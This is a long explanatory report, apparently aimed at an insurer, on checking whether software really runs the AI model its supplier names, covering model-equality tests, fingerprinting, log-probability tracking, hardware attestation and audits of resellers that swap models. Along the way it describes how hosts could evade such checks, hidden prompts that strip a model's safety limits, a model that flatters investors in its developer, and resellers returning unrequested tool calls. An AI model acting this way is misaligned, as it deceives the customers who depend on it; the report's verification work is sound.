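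Many developers publish test results and intended uses, so the zeros across almost 98,000 records suggest that the tool failed to pick them up. The study covers public model pages rather than records that suppliers wrote for their customers. A supplier knows things about its product that no public page contains, but may also have more reason to keep them private.

Automation also worked only in part in a 2024 trial at a large multinational software company, described by Rajbahadur and colleagues. Programs could fill in 40% of the SPDX fields for models from other companies, and people would have had to find the rest. One startup engineer told interviewers that startups usually give documentation low priority, and that he then spent a lot of time explaining the system anyway.

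### Why suppliers do or do not produce them

Friedman and Leiserson know of more than one major contractor that claims to keep AI bills of materials internally, partly in expectation of government requirements. Several companies sell tools for making these records, and at least two open-source projects offer them too. This evidence doesn't show how many suppliers give the records to customers.

Friedman and Leiserson argue that progress has been slow mainly because nobody has agreed on what a record must contain. A supplier that starts now may collect data its customers don't want, or leave out data that a later rule demands. If each customer asks for a different set, the supplier has to prepare the same information several times.

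They doubt that the G7 list solves this. They argue that a list of minimum elements should set a baseline, which is difficult if none of the elements is mandatory. Some elements, such as "security controls", are so open-ended that two suppliers could give answers that can't be compared. They also criticize the G7 group for not basing the list on broad input from industry and other users. Their own starting list is shorter and concentrates on identity, origin, license and integrity. Where a developer keeps its data secret, they would keep the field and have the supplier mark the information as missing.

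A developer may also want to keep its data sources secret because it sees them as part of its competitive advantage, and a supplier gains little from documenting a product if no customer asks. Friedman and Leiserson therefore suggest that customers and governments first require suppliers to keep an internal inventory and use it to answer questions. Customers and governments would then demand a full bill of materials once a common standard exists. Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge that the first step is risky because the customer doesn't see the inventory and has to trust the supplier that it exists and is good enough.

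Their model wording for such a requirement covers more than the formats do now. It requires an inventory of everything "incorporated into or configured as part of" the AI system, including models, datasets, tools and the sources it looks up. The insurer could ask for the same inventory and name system prompts explicitly so that the supplier doesn't overlook them.

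## Testing whether the running model is the one named

The bill of materials for the claims software names Claude Opus 4.8 as the summary model. But the supplier wrote that record and may only be repeating what its host said. Companies in the chain sometimes serve a different model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) documents deceptive claims by unofficial resellers of well-known models. The insurer can look for evidence in the model's answers or, if the host cooperates, in a signed statement from the host's hardware.

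### The null hypothesis

A language model has no single fixed answer to a question. It assigns a probability to every possible answer, and the host's software draws one at random. Cai and colleagues therefore define model substitution in terms of these probabilities. Let P(answer | input) be the probability that the named model gives a certain answer to a certain input, and Q(answer | input) the same probability for the model that the host really serves. The null hypothesis, which the test tries to refute, is that the host is honest:

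H₀: Q(answer | input) = P(answer | input), for all inputs that users send

The alternative is that the two probabilities differ for at least some of those inputs.

The insurer collects answers from the product and from a trusted copy of the named model, called the reference. It measures the difference between the two sets and calculates the probability that chance would produce a difference at least that large if the host were running the named model. If that probability is below a chosen level, usually 5%, the insurer rejects the null hypothesis that the host is running the named model. The chosen level is also the test's false positive rate, and the test's power is the share of real substitutions it catches.

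A test that finds no difference doesn't prove the models are the same, because the sample may have been too small. The null hypothesis also assumes identical settings, so a good test will reject an honest host that runs the right model at a different temperature.

The insurer can download the weights of an openly released model and run its own reference copy. For Claude Opus 4.8, it can buy reference answers directly from Anthropic. These answers are enough for methods that compare only text, but some of the more sensitive methods need the weights.

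### Asking the model its name

A model's own statement about its name is poor evidence of which model is running, as the search for embedded models showed. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) lists 14 models that gave a wrong name or developer. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini gave its name as GPT-4, and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B gave its developer as DeepMind.

Cai and colleagues asked several open models and their quantized versions to identify themselves, 500 times each. At best, the answers included the model's family and developer. When asked about their size or quantization, the models answered correctly less than 5% of the time. The researchers then gave three models a system prompt with the name of Meta's LLaMA. The models mostly adopted that name, though some answers contradicted the prompt.

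Even a correct name would rule out little, because a smaller or quantized model from the same family would give the same one.

### Fingerprinting with LLMmap

Fingerprinting can use the same questions, because even a false answer can help identify a model if other models answer differently. For instance, Google's Gemma models refused to discuss their origin, saying this might "compromise my internal architecture", a reply that Pasquini and colleagues saw from no other model.

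The tool LLMmap sends eight queries to the running model, including a question about who created it, a harmful request that most models refuse, and text that mixes several languages. A small neural network converts the eight answers into a list of numbers and finds the known model with the most similar list.

Pasquini and colleagues designed LLMmap to identify models inside applications. They trained it on simulated applications built on 42 models, with 75 configurations for each model. The configurations varied the temperature and the system prompt, and some added retrieved documents to the input. The test used system prompts that were not in the training data. LLMmap identified the right model 95.3% of the time with all eight of its queries and about 90% with the first three. Accuracy was about 81% for models that the researchers left out of training and only added to the list of candidates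 later.

These results come from simulated applications and from models that are now more than two years old. LLMmap did worst on Llama-3-70B, which it tended to confuse with third-party fine-tuned versions of that model. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested whether LLMmap could identify the parent model of each of 22 models. LLMmap ranked the correct parent first for 5 of them and in the top three for 11.

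The queries are also awkward to send through a claims form. The software may show only a summary and an amount, so the insurer might never see the model's answer to a question about its creator. Some of the queries resemble an attack, and Pasquini and colleagues ask users of the tool to get the application owner's explicit permission before running it.

A fingerprint is meant to stay the same when someone changes the model slightly, so it is unsuitable for detecting slight changes. Cai and colleagues showed this with a related method, a text classifier trained to tell two models apart by their style. In earlier research, such classifiers distinguished different models with about 98% accuracy, and larger from smaller models of the same series with about 80%. When Cai and colleagues trained theirs to distinguish four models from their 8-bit versions, accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, no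 better than chance.

### The model equality test

A usable test has to compare whole sets of answers. Checking whether two answers are identical is unreliable even with the temperature set to zero, so that the model always picks its most likely next word. When Cai and colleagues tried this with two open models on 100 questions, the answers from commercial hosts never exactly matched those from their own copies, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

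Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed such a test. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two probability distributions. It needs a function k, called a kernel, that scores how similar two answers are. Let a and a′ be two random answers from the named model P, and b and b′ two random answers from the served model Q. E stands for the average over many such draws. Then:

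MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2 · E[k(a, b)]

The first two terms measure how similar each model's answers are to one another, and the last measures how similar one model's answers are to the other's. If the models are the same, all three averages are equal and the result is zero.

Suppose the claims model answers a question with "yes" or "no". The named model outputs "yes" 80% of the time, and the substitute does so 60% of the time. The kernel is 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't.

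- Two answers from the named model match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.
- Two answers from the substitute match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52.
- One answer from each matches with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56.

The squared discrepancy is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08.

If the host sends only a fifth of the requests to the substitute, the product says "yes" 76% of the time. The same calculation then gives 0.0032, which is 25 times smaller, because the squared discrepancy shrinks with the square of the substituted share. With 100 answers from each side, chance typically moves the gap between the two shares of "yes" by about 6 percentage points, which is enough to hide a 4-point gap but not a 20-point one.

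Partial substitution can also happen by accident. At its peak, one of the 2025 faults at Anthropic affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, and it took weeks to find.

For longer answers, Gao and colleagues use a kernel that counts the positions at which two answers have the same token (a word or piece of a word). To test whether the discrepancy between two sets of answers is larger than chance would produce, they can mix the sets, repeatedly split the answers at random into two new sets, and recalculate the discrepancy each time. If hardly any of the random splits give a discrepancy as large as the original, the two original sets probably come from different distributions.

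In the main experiment, models continued 25 short passages from Wikipedia, ten times each on average. Across several kinds of quantization and watermarking (hidden patterns that mark a text as machine-written), the test had a median power of 77.4%. It also detected a model that the researchers had fine-tuned on computer code, although none of the test passages contained code. When the researchers replaced one model with another, the test always detected the change, except between some Llama models, where its power was about 75%.

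Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial endpoints, each one model at one host, in the summer of 2024. All served Meta's Llama models, so the researchers could compare their answers with those from Meta's published weights. They flagged 11 of the 31. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test and several of Amazon's failed too, while those of Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI. Each audit cost a dollar or less.

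The test can't distinguish a cheaper model from a watermark or a badly implemented temperature setting, so a flagged endpoint is not necessarily a case of fraud. But some of the differences were large. On one task, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

Cai and colleagues got much weaker results with the same test. On smaller models, its power stayed below 20% even when the host replaced every answer with one from an 8-bit version. The test worked better on larger models, but when only 20% of the answers came from the 8-bit version, its power fell to about 5%, which is the false positive rate. The two studies conflict less than it seems, because the test detects large changes much more reliably than small or occasional ones. When Gao and colleagues compared texts letter by letter, as an outside customer usually has to, they detected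 a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B every time but an 8-bit version only 7% of the time.

### The rank-based uniformity test

The model equality test needs several answers to each question, and a host could notice the repetition. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per question from the host and can use ordinary questions, but the tester has to run the named model on their own computers.

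For each question, the tester gets one answer from the host and 100 from its own copy of the named model. It scores each answer by how far down the copy's list of likely next tokens the chosen tokens were, then ranks the host's answer among the 100. If the host serves the same model, its answer is equally likely to have any rank, so the ranks spread evenly over many questions. If the host serves a different model, the ranks tend to cluster. The Cramér–von Mises test, a standard statistical test, measures how far the ranks are from an even spread.

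Zhu and colleagues compared their test with the MMD test, using 100 answers from the host for each. They varied the substituted share from 0 to 100% and averaged the power over that range, so a score near 1 means that a test catches even occasional substitution:

| What the host serves instead | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
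| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| The right model with a hidden prompt that removes its safety limits | 0.86–0.90 | 0.75–0.82 |

Both tests detected the hidden prompts more easily than they detected any quantized model. This is encouraging for anyone worried about misaligned behavior, since such a prompt can change how a model behaves far more than 8-bit storage does. But these prompts were crude, and a short instruction that affects only water damage claims might leave most answers unchanged.

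The rank test was also less sensitive to a harmless fault. One commercial host left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. The MMD test flagged this host every time until the researchers put the space back.

The insurer couldn't use the rank test on Claude Opus 4.8, because Anthropic doesn't release the weights. Zhu and colleagues also haven't tried it against a host that knows exactly how the test works.

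### Comparing log probabilities

Along with the text, some hosts return each token's log probability, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to it, and often the values for a few runners-up. A "yes" at 80% and a "yes" at 60% look the same as text, but their log probabilities differ from the first answer.

In the first version of their study, Cai and colleagues called comparing log probabilities the strongest of the software methods. Even under controlled conditions, though, the same model's log probabilities varied with the type of processor and the software, when in theory they should be identical. Busy hosts also process many customers' requests together, which shifts the values further. In the abstract of a later version, Cai and colleagues call software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable" and conclude that the random variation at real hosts defeats log probability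 checks.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses log probabilities to detect changes in a model, even though they vary between identical requests. The method compares an endpoint with its own earlier answers instead of with a copy on another machine, and averages over repeated requests to smooth out the variation. Each request is the single letter "x", and the model returns one token. On five small open models, the method could detect a change as slight as one step of fine-tuning. Checking an endpoint every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared with $146 for the model equality test.

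The main obstacle is access to log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models from many hosts, returned them. In March 2025, according to Cai and colleagues, neither Anthropic nor AWS's model service returned them. Where they are available, the supplier receives them and has no reason to show them to the insurer in the claims software.

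### Honest hosts that differ from the reference

Testers usually don't know how an honest host would run the model, although the tests described so far assume they do. Hosts choose their own default temperature, discourage repetition to different degrees and may add a system prompt, and they mostly don't document these choices. An honest host could therefore produce many different distributions of answers, and a fair test should accept all of them.

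In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) raised the alarm thresholds of the MMD test and the rank test until neither flagged the model under a range of legitimate settings. With 200 requests, both tests then had zero power to detect a host that replaced 10% of the answers, because the legitimate differences between hosts were larger than the effect of the substitution.

Their own method distinguishes a changed setting such as temperature, which shifts all the answers together, from partial substitution, which adds a few odd ones. A local copy of the named model scores how surprising each answer is. The method then finds the single temperature that best fits the whole set and counts the answers still very surprising at that temperature. On 26 honest endpoints, the false positive rate was never above 6.9%. With 200 requests, the method detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time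 in 13 of 16 settings. It did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model. In one setting, it almost never detected the older release, even when a quarter of the answers came from that release.

One result from Mei and colleagues matters especially for embedded models. They had set aside a host that openly adds its own system prompt. Their method flagged this host in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of audits with long ones, although they had no evidence that it served the wrong model.

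### When the model sits inside a product

Every supplier with a system prompt resembles that host. The insurer could send the same claim to Anthropic's own service, but without the supplier's instructions, documents and settings, the answers would differ even if the supplier used the model it named. The insurer therefore has no clean reference, and a difference would not show whether the supplier used another model.

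Mei and colleagues included a default system prompt among the settings their method should accept, but the method still flagged the host that added its own system prompt. Pasquini and colleagues trained LLMmap on many different system prompts, so it may handle them better, but it can only identify which known model fits best. The insurer might be able to use it to learn that the summaries come from a Llama model rather than a Claude model, but it would be much less useful for distinguishing Claude Opus 4.8 from a close relative.

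The supplier is in a better position, because it knows most of the text it sends to the host. It could send 200 of these requests to AWS and the same 200 to Anthropic directly, with the same settings, and run a model equality test on the answers. The insurer can ask for the results, which would be useful if it doubted the host, but much less so if it doubted the supplier. For the invoice reader, the supplier would have to provide the reference too, since nobody else has the fine-tuned weights.

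A provider that wants to cheat can treat test queries differently from ordinary ones. Tests are therefore more convincing if their inputs look like normal work and nobody outside the insurer has seen them.

### A baseline from acceptance day

Without an outside reference, the insurer can compare the product's current outputs with its earlier ones. Gao and colleagues point out that the reference in a model equality test can be the same service at an earlier time. Both samples then reflect the supplier's prompt and settings, so the insurer doesn't need to know them.

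The best time to record the baseline is when the insurer accepts the software, because it has probably just tested the product thoroughly. It could proceed like this:

1. Write about 30 made-up claims that resemble real ones but contain no real person's data. Keep them private.
2. Run each claim ten times through a test account that can't trigger payments. Save the summaries, the recommended amounts and the date.
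3. Repeat the whole set a few days later, before anyone has changed the product, to learn how much the answers vary anyway.
4. Run the set again every month and after every announced update. Compare the new answers with the baseline by the same random reshuffling that Gao and colleagues use.

The comparison can use simple features, such as the average amount, the length of the summary, and how often the software recommends paying in full. These are easier to interpret than a distance between texts and would also show the insurer whether the change matters for its work.

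The choice of claims affects how sensitive the baseline is. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) looked for inputs that make two tokens almost equally likely in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. At temperature zero, a model normally gives the same token every time, and a small change to its weights makes no visible difference. If two tokens are tied, however, the answer alternates between them, and even a tiny change to the weights can make one of them disappear. The researchers found such inputs by sending random short texts three times each and keeping those that produced more than one answer.

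They monitored 53 commercial endpoints this way for 23 days, with up to five inputs per endpoint and three requests per input each day. Eight endpoints changed and stayed changed. In one case the host, Together AI, had announced in its public changelog that it now redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to one with 14 billion. Checking an endpoint every hour would have cost about $0.52 a year on average.

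The insurer can't set the temperature or send single words, but it could apply the same idea by testing claims on which the software sometimes recommends full payment and sometimes partial payment. These should reveal more than clear-cut claims. If the software recommends full payment in half of the runs at acceptance and in none of them six months later, something has changed.

The insurer can't tell from the baseline what changed. A new system prompt, an updated policy document, a quantized model and a different model can all change the answers, and so can the current date if the software adds it to each request. The insurer has to ask the supplier, but it can now ask about a particular month and show the evidence.

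The baseline also does not establish which model was running at the start. If the supplier was already using a cheaper model on acceptance day and kept using it, every later comparison would show no change. The comparisons would also miss any misaligned behavior that was already present. A baseline therefore works best alongside other evidence from the time of acceptance, such as a signed model record.

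### Attestation by the host's hardware

Attestation doesn't rely on the answers at all. It uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor whose contents even the owner of the machine is not supposed to be able to read or change. Nvidia's recent Hopper and Blackwell chips, which run many large models, offer this protection together with a suitable main processor. In outline, a check works as follows:

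1. The host starts its model-serving software inside the protected area.
2. The hardware computes a hash of the software as it loads. The software in turn computes a hash of the model's weights.
3. The customer sends a random number, so that the host can't reuse an old statement.
4. The hardware signs the hashes and the random number with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
5. The customer checks the signature and compares the hashes with the published ones for the software and the named model.
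6. The customer sends its requests over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area, so that the answers must come from the software it has just checked.

Quantizing a model changes its hash, so attestation can expose the 8-bit versions that the statistical tests missed, using a single check instead of hundreds of answers. The host also can't pass by treating test queries differently, as long as the software the customer checked has no way to send requests elsewhere. Cai and colleagues want that software's source code to be open for this reason.

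The protection slows the model down. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100, a Hopper chip, and found that it produced about 3% less text per second with the protection on when handling 64 requests at once, and 15% less when handling a single request. For newer Blackwell chips, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a loss of 1–3% when everything was configured well, but 30–40% with standard software. A host that switches the protection on without further configuration could therefore see the larger loss. Asad and Grunseid both work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, so they have an interest in reporting a low figure.

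Attestation requires the customer to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the host. In October 2025, however, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that breaks this protection. They attached a cheap device to a server's memory and extracted the keys that Intel processors use to sign attestations, so they could forge attestations that looked valid. The attack requires physical access to the server, which the host has. Attestation therefore protects better against a host that is careless or has been hacked by outsiders than against one that is determined to cheat.

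Google's cloud already rents out protected machines with H100 chips, according to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). A supplier that runs an open model could use one and publish the attestation. For a rented model with secret weights, the host must offer attestation, and the developer must publish a hash or have someone independent confirm it. Cai and colleagues see this need for cooperation as the main barrier.

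The supplier's servers are between the insurer and the host, so the supplier could forward a genuine attestation for Claude Opus 4.8 and still send the insurer's claims to another model. To rule this out, the supplier would have to run its own software in a protected area too, or the host would have to sign each answer in a way the insurer can check.

If all of this worked, the insurer would know which weights had produced its summaries, but not whether those weights contain an unwanted tendency, because the hardware only compares hashes. Betley and colleagues observed that Claude Opus 4.8 gave lower odds of an AI crash to someone investing in Anthropic, and a fully attested copy would still do this.

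## Documented cases of undisclosed model substitution

In the best-known case of an undisclosed model, a programmer found the model's name by reading a web request, without a statistical test. The supplier had not disclosed where its model came from, which is different from swapping one named model for another. Audits of companies that resell access to well-known models have found clearer signs of substitution, though no reseller has confirmed the findings.

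### Cursor's Composer 2

Cursor sells software that uses AI models to write code. In March 2026 it released a model called Composer 2 under its own brand and advertised it as "frontier-level coding intelligence". Composer 2 cost a tenth as much as Claude Opus 4.6 for the same amount of input, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). Cursor didn't mention in the announcement that it had started from another company's model.

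A developer known as Fynn discovered this within hours, according to VentureBeat. Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a proxy on their own computer and found the model name "accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast" in an outgoing request. Anysphere makes Cursor. "kimi-k2p5" refers to Kimi K2.5, an openly released model from Moonshot, and "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Fynn's post drew 2.6 million views.

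The method worked partly by luck. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, Composer 1.5, and Fynn thought that leaving it open for Composer 2 was "probably an oversight". Cursor soon blocked it for Composer 2 too, so a customer who tried the same method a month later would probably have found nothing.

The Decoder reports instead that Moonshot employees exposed the connection by examining the model. Both accounts may be true, but VentureBeat's is more specific and includes the name that Fynn found.

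Cursor confirmed the finding the same day. Lee Robinson, its vice president of developer education, said that about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss" not to have mentioned Kimi from the start and promised to do so for the next model. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said the company used Kimi K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership".

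Moonshot's statement answers the suspicion that Cursor had taken the model without permission, but not the question of whether Cursor met the license's attribution requirements from the first day, which VentureBeat doubts. Cursor's reasons for its silence are also unconfirmed. The Decoder suspects that Cursor didn't want to admit it couldn't build a leading model from scratch, and VentureBeat says some customers are wary of Chinese technology.

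Customers who chose Composer 2 did receive Composer 2, so this was not model substitution. But they weren't told that its base model was Kimi K2.5, so they couldn't look up what researchers had found about that model. Even if they had known, those findings would have covered only part of Composer 2's behavior. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor trained the model further on code and then rewarded it for solving programming tasks. During this second stage, the model developed new behaviors that nobody could have found by testing Kimi K2.5, such as writing long chains of reasoning in code comments. Cursor watched for such behaviors and sometimes added rewards to correct them.

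Cursor has disclosed more since then. According to the technical report, published the same month as the release, Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 after comparing possible base models on its own code and on coding knowledge. Cursor's product page, *Composer*, names Kimi K2.5 as the base of the next version, Composer 2.5, and puts Cursor's own share of the computing power at 85%. Cursor has still not disclosed the data it used for the additional training, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

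The origin of Cursor's models later became a political issue. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that American companies already used Chinese open models widely and that much of this use was "hard to track". They also warned that these models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees' examples were Anysphere, Airbnb and DoorDash, and that all three had briefed the lawmakers on how they used the models. The committees' complaint was about the models' Chinese origin, not about whether a company had misled its customers about which model it used.

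According to Constantin (2026, *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*), Cursor may stop using Chinese models. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, and the two companies are training a larger model from scratch. The product became Grok Build on November 30 (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). Customers who keep the same software may therefore soon be using a model with a different origin, under a different product name.

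### The CISPA audit of resellers

Researchers at CISPA, a German information security center, looked for model substitution among unofficial resellers. These companies sell access to models such as GPT-5 at a lower price, or in countries where the developer doesn't offer them, and don't document where they send customers' requests. Their paper, *Real Money, Fake Models*, calls these services shadow APIs (an API is an interface through which one program uses another).

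To find the resellers, the researchers started with 2,113 papers with published code from two AI conferences in 2024. In 92 of these projects, the code called a rented language model, and 21 of the 92 used a shadow API. The researchers then searched GitHub for the shadow APIs' web addresses, which led them to more projects and resellers. In total, they found 17 services and 187 papers that relied on them. Fifteen of the services belonged to individuals whose identity the researchers couldn't verify, and four had shut down by the time the study came out.

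The researchers audited three of the 17, which they call A, E and H, choosing services that were popular, accessible and sold a wide range of models. Each offered the same eight models, which made 24 endpoints. On 11 of the 24, or 45.83%, the fingerprinting tool LLMmap matched the answers to a different model from the one the reseller sold. These are some of the mismatches:

| Model sold | Reseller | Closest match |
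|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | A and E | GLM-4-9B, a small open model |
| GPT-4o-mini | H | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | A and H | DeepSeek-Chat, which doesn't reason before answering |
| GPT-4o-mini | A | GPT-4o, a larger model |
| GPT-5-mini | H | GPT-5, a larger model |

The first three rows are what one would expect from a reseller trying to save money. The last two are harder to explain that way, because the reseller would be supplying a more expensive model than the customer ordered. Some of the 11 mismatches may therefore be LLMmap errors.

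The GPT-5 result is also puzzling, because the supposed GLM-4-9B scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a difficult mathematics test. One would expect a much larger gap from such a small model. The researchers suggest that a substitute can score nearly as well as the original on standard tests. The resellers may instead have used a model missing from LLMmap's list.

A cheap substitute can be hard to notice on some tasks. The researchers ran Qwen2.5-7B themselves and compared it with the official GPT-4o-mini. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen answered 42.93% correctly and GPT-4o-mini 44.61%. On the mathematics test, the scores were 3.33% and 14.44%. A buyer who tried only the science questions would have had little reason to suspect a substitution.

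Gemini-2.5-flash had the largest drop in quality. It correctly answered 83.82% of the questions from a US medical licensing exam through Google's own service, but about 37% through each of the three resellers. One question was about a patient in labor with heavy bleeding who asks to leave a hospital that isn't equipped for her case. Google's service gave the correct next step in all three runs, while all three resellers gave the same wrong one every time.

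Yet LLMmap identified all three endpoints as Gemini-2.5-flash, so the drop in score is not evidence of a swap. The researchers guess that the resellers used the real model but switched off or sharply limited its reasoning to save money. They couldn't explain why three separate services had almost the same score. Identity checks alone are therefore not enough for the insurer, because a supplier could run the model named in the contract at a setting that makes it much worse.

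Paying more didn't protect customers either. Reseller A charged about seven times Google's price for Gemini-2.0-flash, but its answers looked like those of Gemini-2.5-flash. Across the 24 endpoints, price didn't predict how much accuracy a customer lost.

The researchers limit their conclusions to the three services they audited between September and December 2025, and don't extend them to the other 14. They also caution that a match with another model supports a suspicion of substitution but doesn't prove which model was running or that the reseller intended to deceive anyone. The insurer's supplier, which rents its model from AWS, is very different from these resellers. The 45.83% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how often business software contains a substituted model.

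### How often a flag would be right

To measure their methods' error rates, the CISPA researchers built six endpoints, three that served the claimed model and three that served a substitute: GLM-4-9B presented as GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-flash as Gemini-2.0-flash, and DeepSeek-Chat as DeepSeek-Reasoner. Fingerprinting wrongly flagged the genuine endpoints in 3% of checks and missed a substitute in 5%. For the model equality test, the rates were 4.67% and 18.67%. Real substitutions are probably harder to detect, since the test endpoints used the substitute for every answer and the researchers had picked the substitutes from mismatches they had already seen.

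Even with such low error rates, many flags can be wrong if substitution is rare. Suppose a company fingerprints 50 products and 5 of them run a substitute model. On average, the check flags 4.75 of those 5 and 1.35 of the other 45, so about 78% of the flags are correct. If only one product runs a substitute, the check flags it 95% of the time but also flags an average of 1.47 of the other 49, so only about 39% of the flags are correct.

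The result depends heavily on the false positive rate. The last row of this table combines the highest rate in *API-TAIL*, 6.9%, with the 5% of misses from the CISPA check:

| Check | Flags that are right if 5 of 50 are substituted | If 1 of 50 is substituted |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprinting (3% false positives, 5% misses) | 78% | 39% |
| Model equality test (4.67% and 18.67%) | 66% | 26% |
| A check with 6.9% false positives and 5% misses | 60% | 22% |

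A second check helps a great deal if its errors have different causes from those of the first. If fingerprinting and the equality test erred independently, about 92% of the products flagged by both would really have a substituted model, even if only one of the 50 products did. In practice their errors probably overlap, because an unusual system prompt could make both methods flag a product whose model had not been substituted.

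When model substitution is rare, a flag from a single check is a good reason to ask the supplier about it, but weak evidence for an accusation.

### Twenty resellers in late 2026

In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They asked questions that the real model usually gets right and cheaper models often get wrong, and compared each reseller's score with that of the official service. Unlike the CISPA team, they didn't try to identify the model behind an endpoint.

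Wu and colleagues wrote 96 questions, tried them on both models and three cheaper ones, and selected 25 for each of the two. They sent each reseller every question five times. To estimate how often the test would detect partial substitution, they also mixed answers from the real model with answers from a known substitute. When Claude Haiku 4.5 supplied 10% of the answers in place of Opus 5, the test detected the substitution in 94% of simulations. When GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper relative of Astra, supplied 25% of Astra's answers, the test detected it in only 4%. They consider both figures optimistic because they selected the questions using the same substitutes.

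In the first round, nine of the 20 resellers gave noticeably different answers from the official service for at least one model. Seven of the nine were among the ten that charged less than the official price, though a difference this large between the two price groups would arise by chance about 7% of the time. In the worst case, a reseller's version of Opus 5 answered 41% of the questions correctly, compared with 100% for Anthropic's own.

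Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. Six of the nine resellers flagged in the first round were flagged again, along with two new ones. One of the new ones charged the official price and had matched the official Astra in the first round, so a single check would have cleared it. In the second round, its score was about 25 points lower. When asked about the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature, it sometimes answered correctly and sometimes said the prize had not yet been awarded. The reseller may have been sending part of its traffic to an older model, but the test can't identify which one.

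The resellers' token counts were another clue. Providers charge by the token, so they report how many tokens each request contained. For the same question, OpenAI's service reported 36 input tokens and three of the resellers reported about 4,400. Either a long hidden system prompt or inflated counts would explain the difference. Wu and colleagues could compare the reports with the account balance at one of the three, and found that it had charged for the extra tokens.

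The insurer never sees these counts, but its supplier does. A supplier that knows the length of its own requests could notice if a company further up the chain seemed to be adding thousands of tokens of instructions.

Four resellers also returned requests to use a tool after the researchers had switched tools off. The tool did nothing, and this didn't happen again in the second round, but a tool in the claims software might open a payment. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend that the customer's own software reject any tool request it hasn't permitted, whatever the reseller promises.

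The researchers don't name any of the resellers or accuse them of bad intent. They also stress that a different system prompt, a different setting or stored answers could explain a low score just as well as another model could.

### Changes under an unchanged name

Established providers can change a model without changing its name, and may do so openly. Cursor says it trains Composer on real users' interactions and releases improved versions several times a day. A programmer who selects Composer in the morning and again in the afternoon may therefore be using different weights.

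Frequent updates like these make the other checks less useful. A baseline recorded when a company accepts the software may be out of date the same day, and a researcher's finding about one version may not hold for the next. Each change is probably small, but they add up, and no customer can test every version.

A host may also redirect requests from one model to another, as Together AI did with a Mistral model. Together AI announced the change in its changelog, but people using a product built on that model had no reason to read it.

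Wu and colleagues treat a fallback that the customer has accepted as part of normal service. In a longer supply chain, that customer is the supplier. If the claims supplier agrees that AWS may use another model during an outage, AWS has been honest with the supplier, but the insurer has still been told of only one model unless the supplier passes the information on.

Version names can be confusing even without redirection. One of the 20 resellers labeled 101 of 185 answers with a dated version of GPT-6 Astra and the rest with the undated name. The undated name may have pointed to the same version, or the reseller may have sent requests through two routes. A customer who records the exact name returned with each answer can at least ask the reseller about any inconsistency.

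### Mistaken accusations

Models often get their own names wrong, so a customer who relies on a model's answer can easily accuse an honest supplier of substitution. Suppose an insurer's contract names Claude Opus 4.8, but the software answers "GPT-4" when a claims handler asks which model it is. If the insurer sent a formal complaint based on that answer, the supplier might be able to disprove it in an afternoon and would probably take the next complaint less seriously.

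Wu and colleagues found several subtler clues that could have led to false accusations. For example, they sent both a reseller and Anthropic an instruction not to search the web. The reseller's version of Opus 5 mentioned this instruction, which could have been mistaken for part of a hidden system prompt.

Another reseller's Opus 5 scored about 19 points below the official one and did no better in the second round. That reseller seems to add instructions for a coding assistant to each request, and it reported about 59,500 more input tokens per request than Anthropic did. The extra instructions may fully explain the low score.

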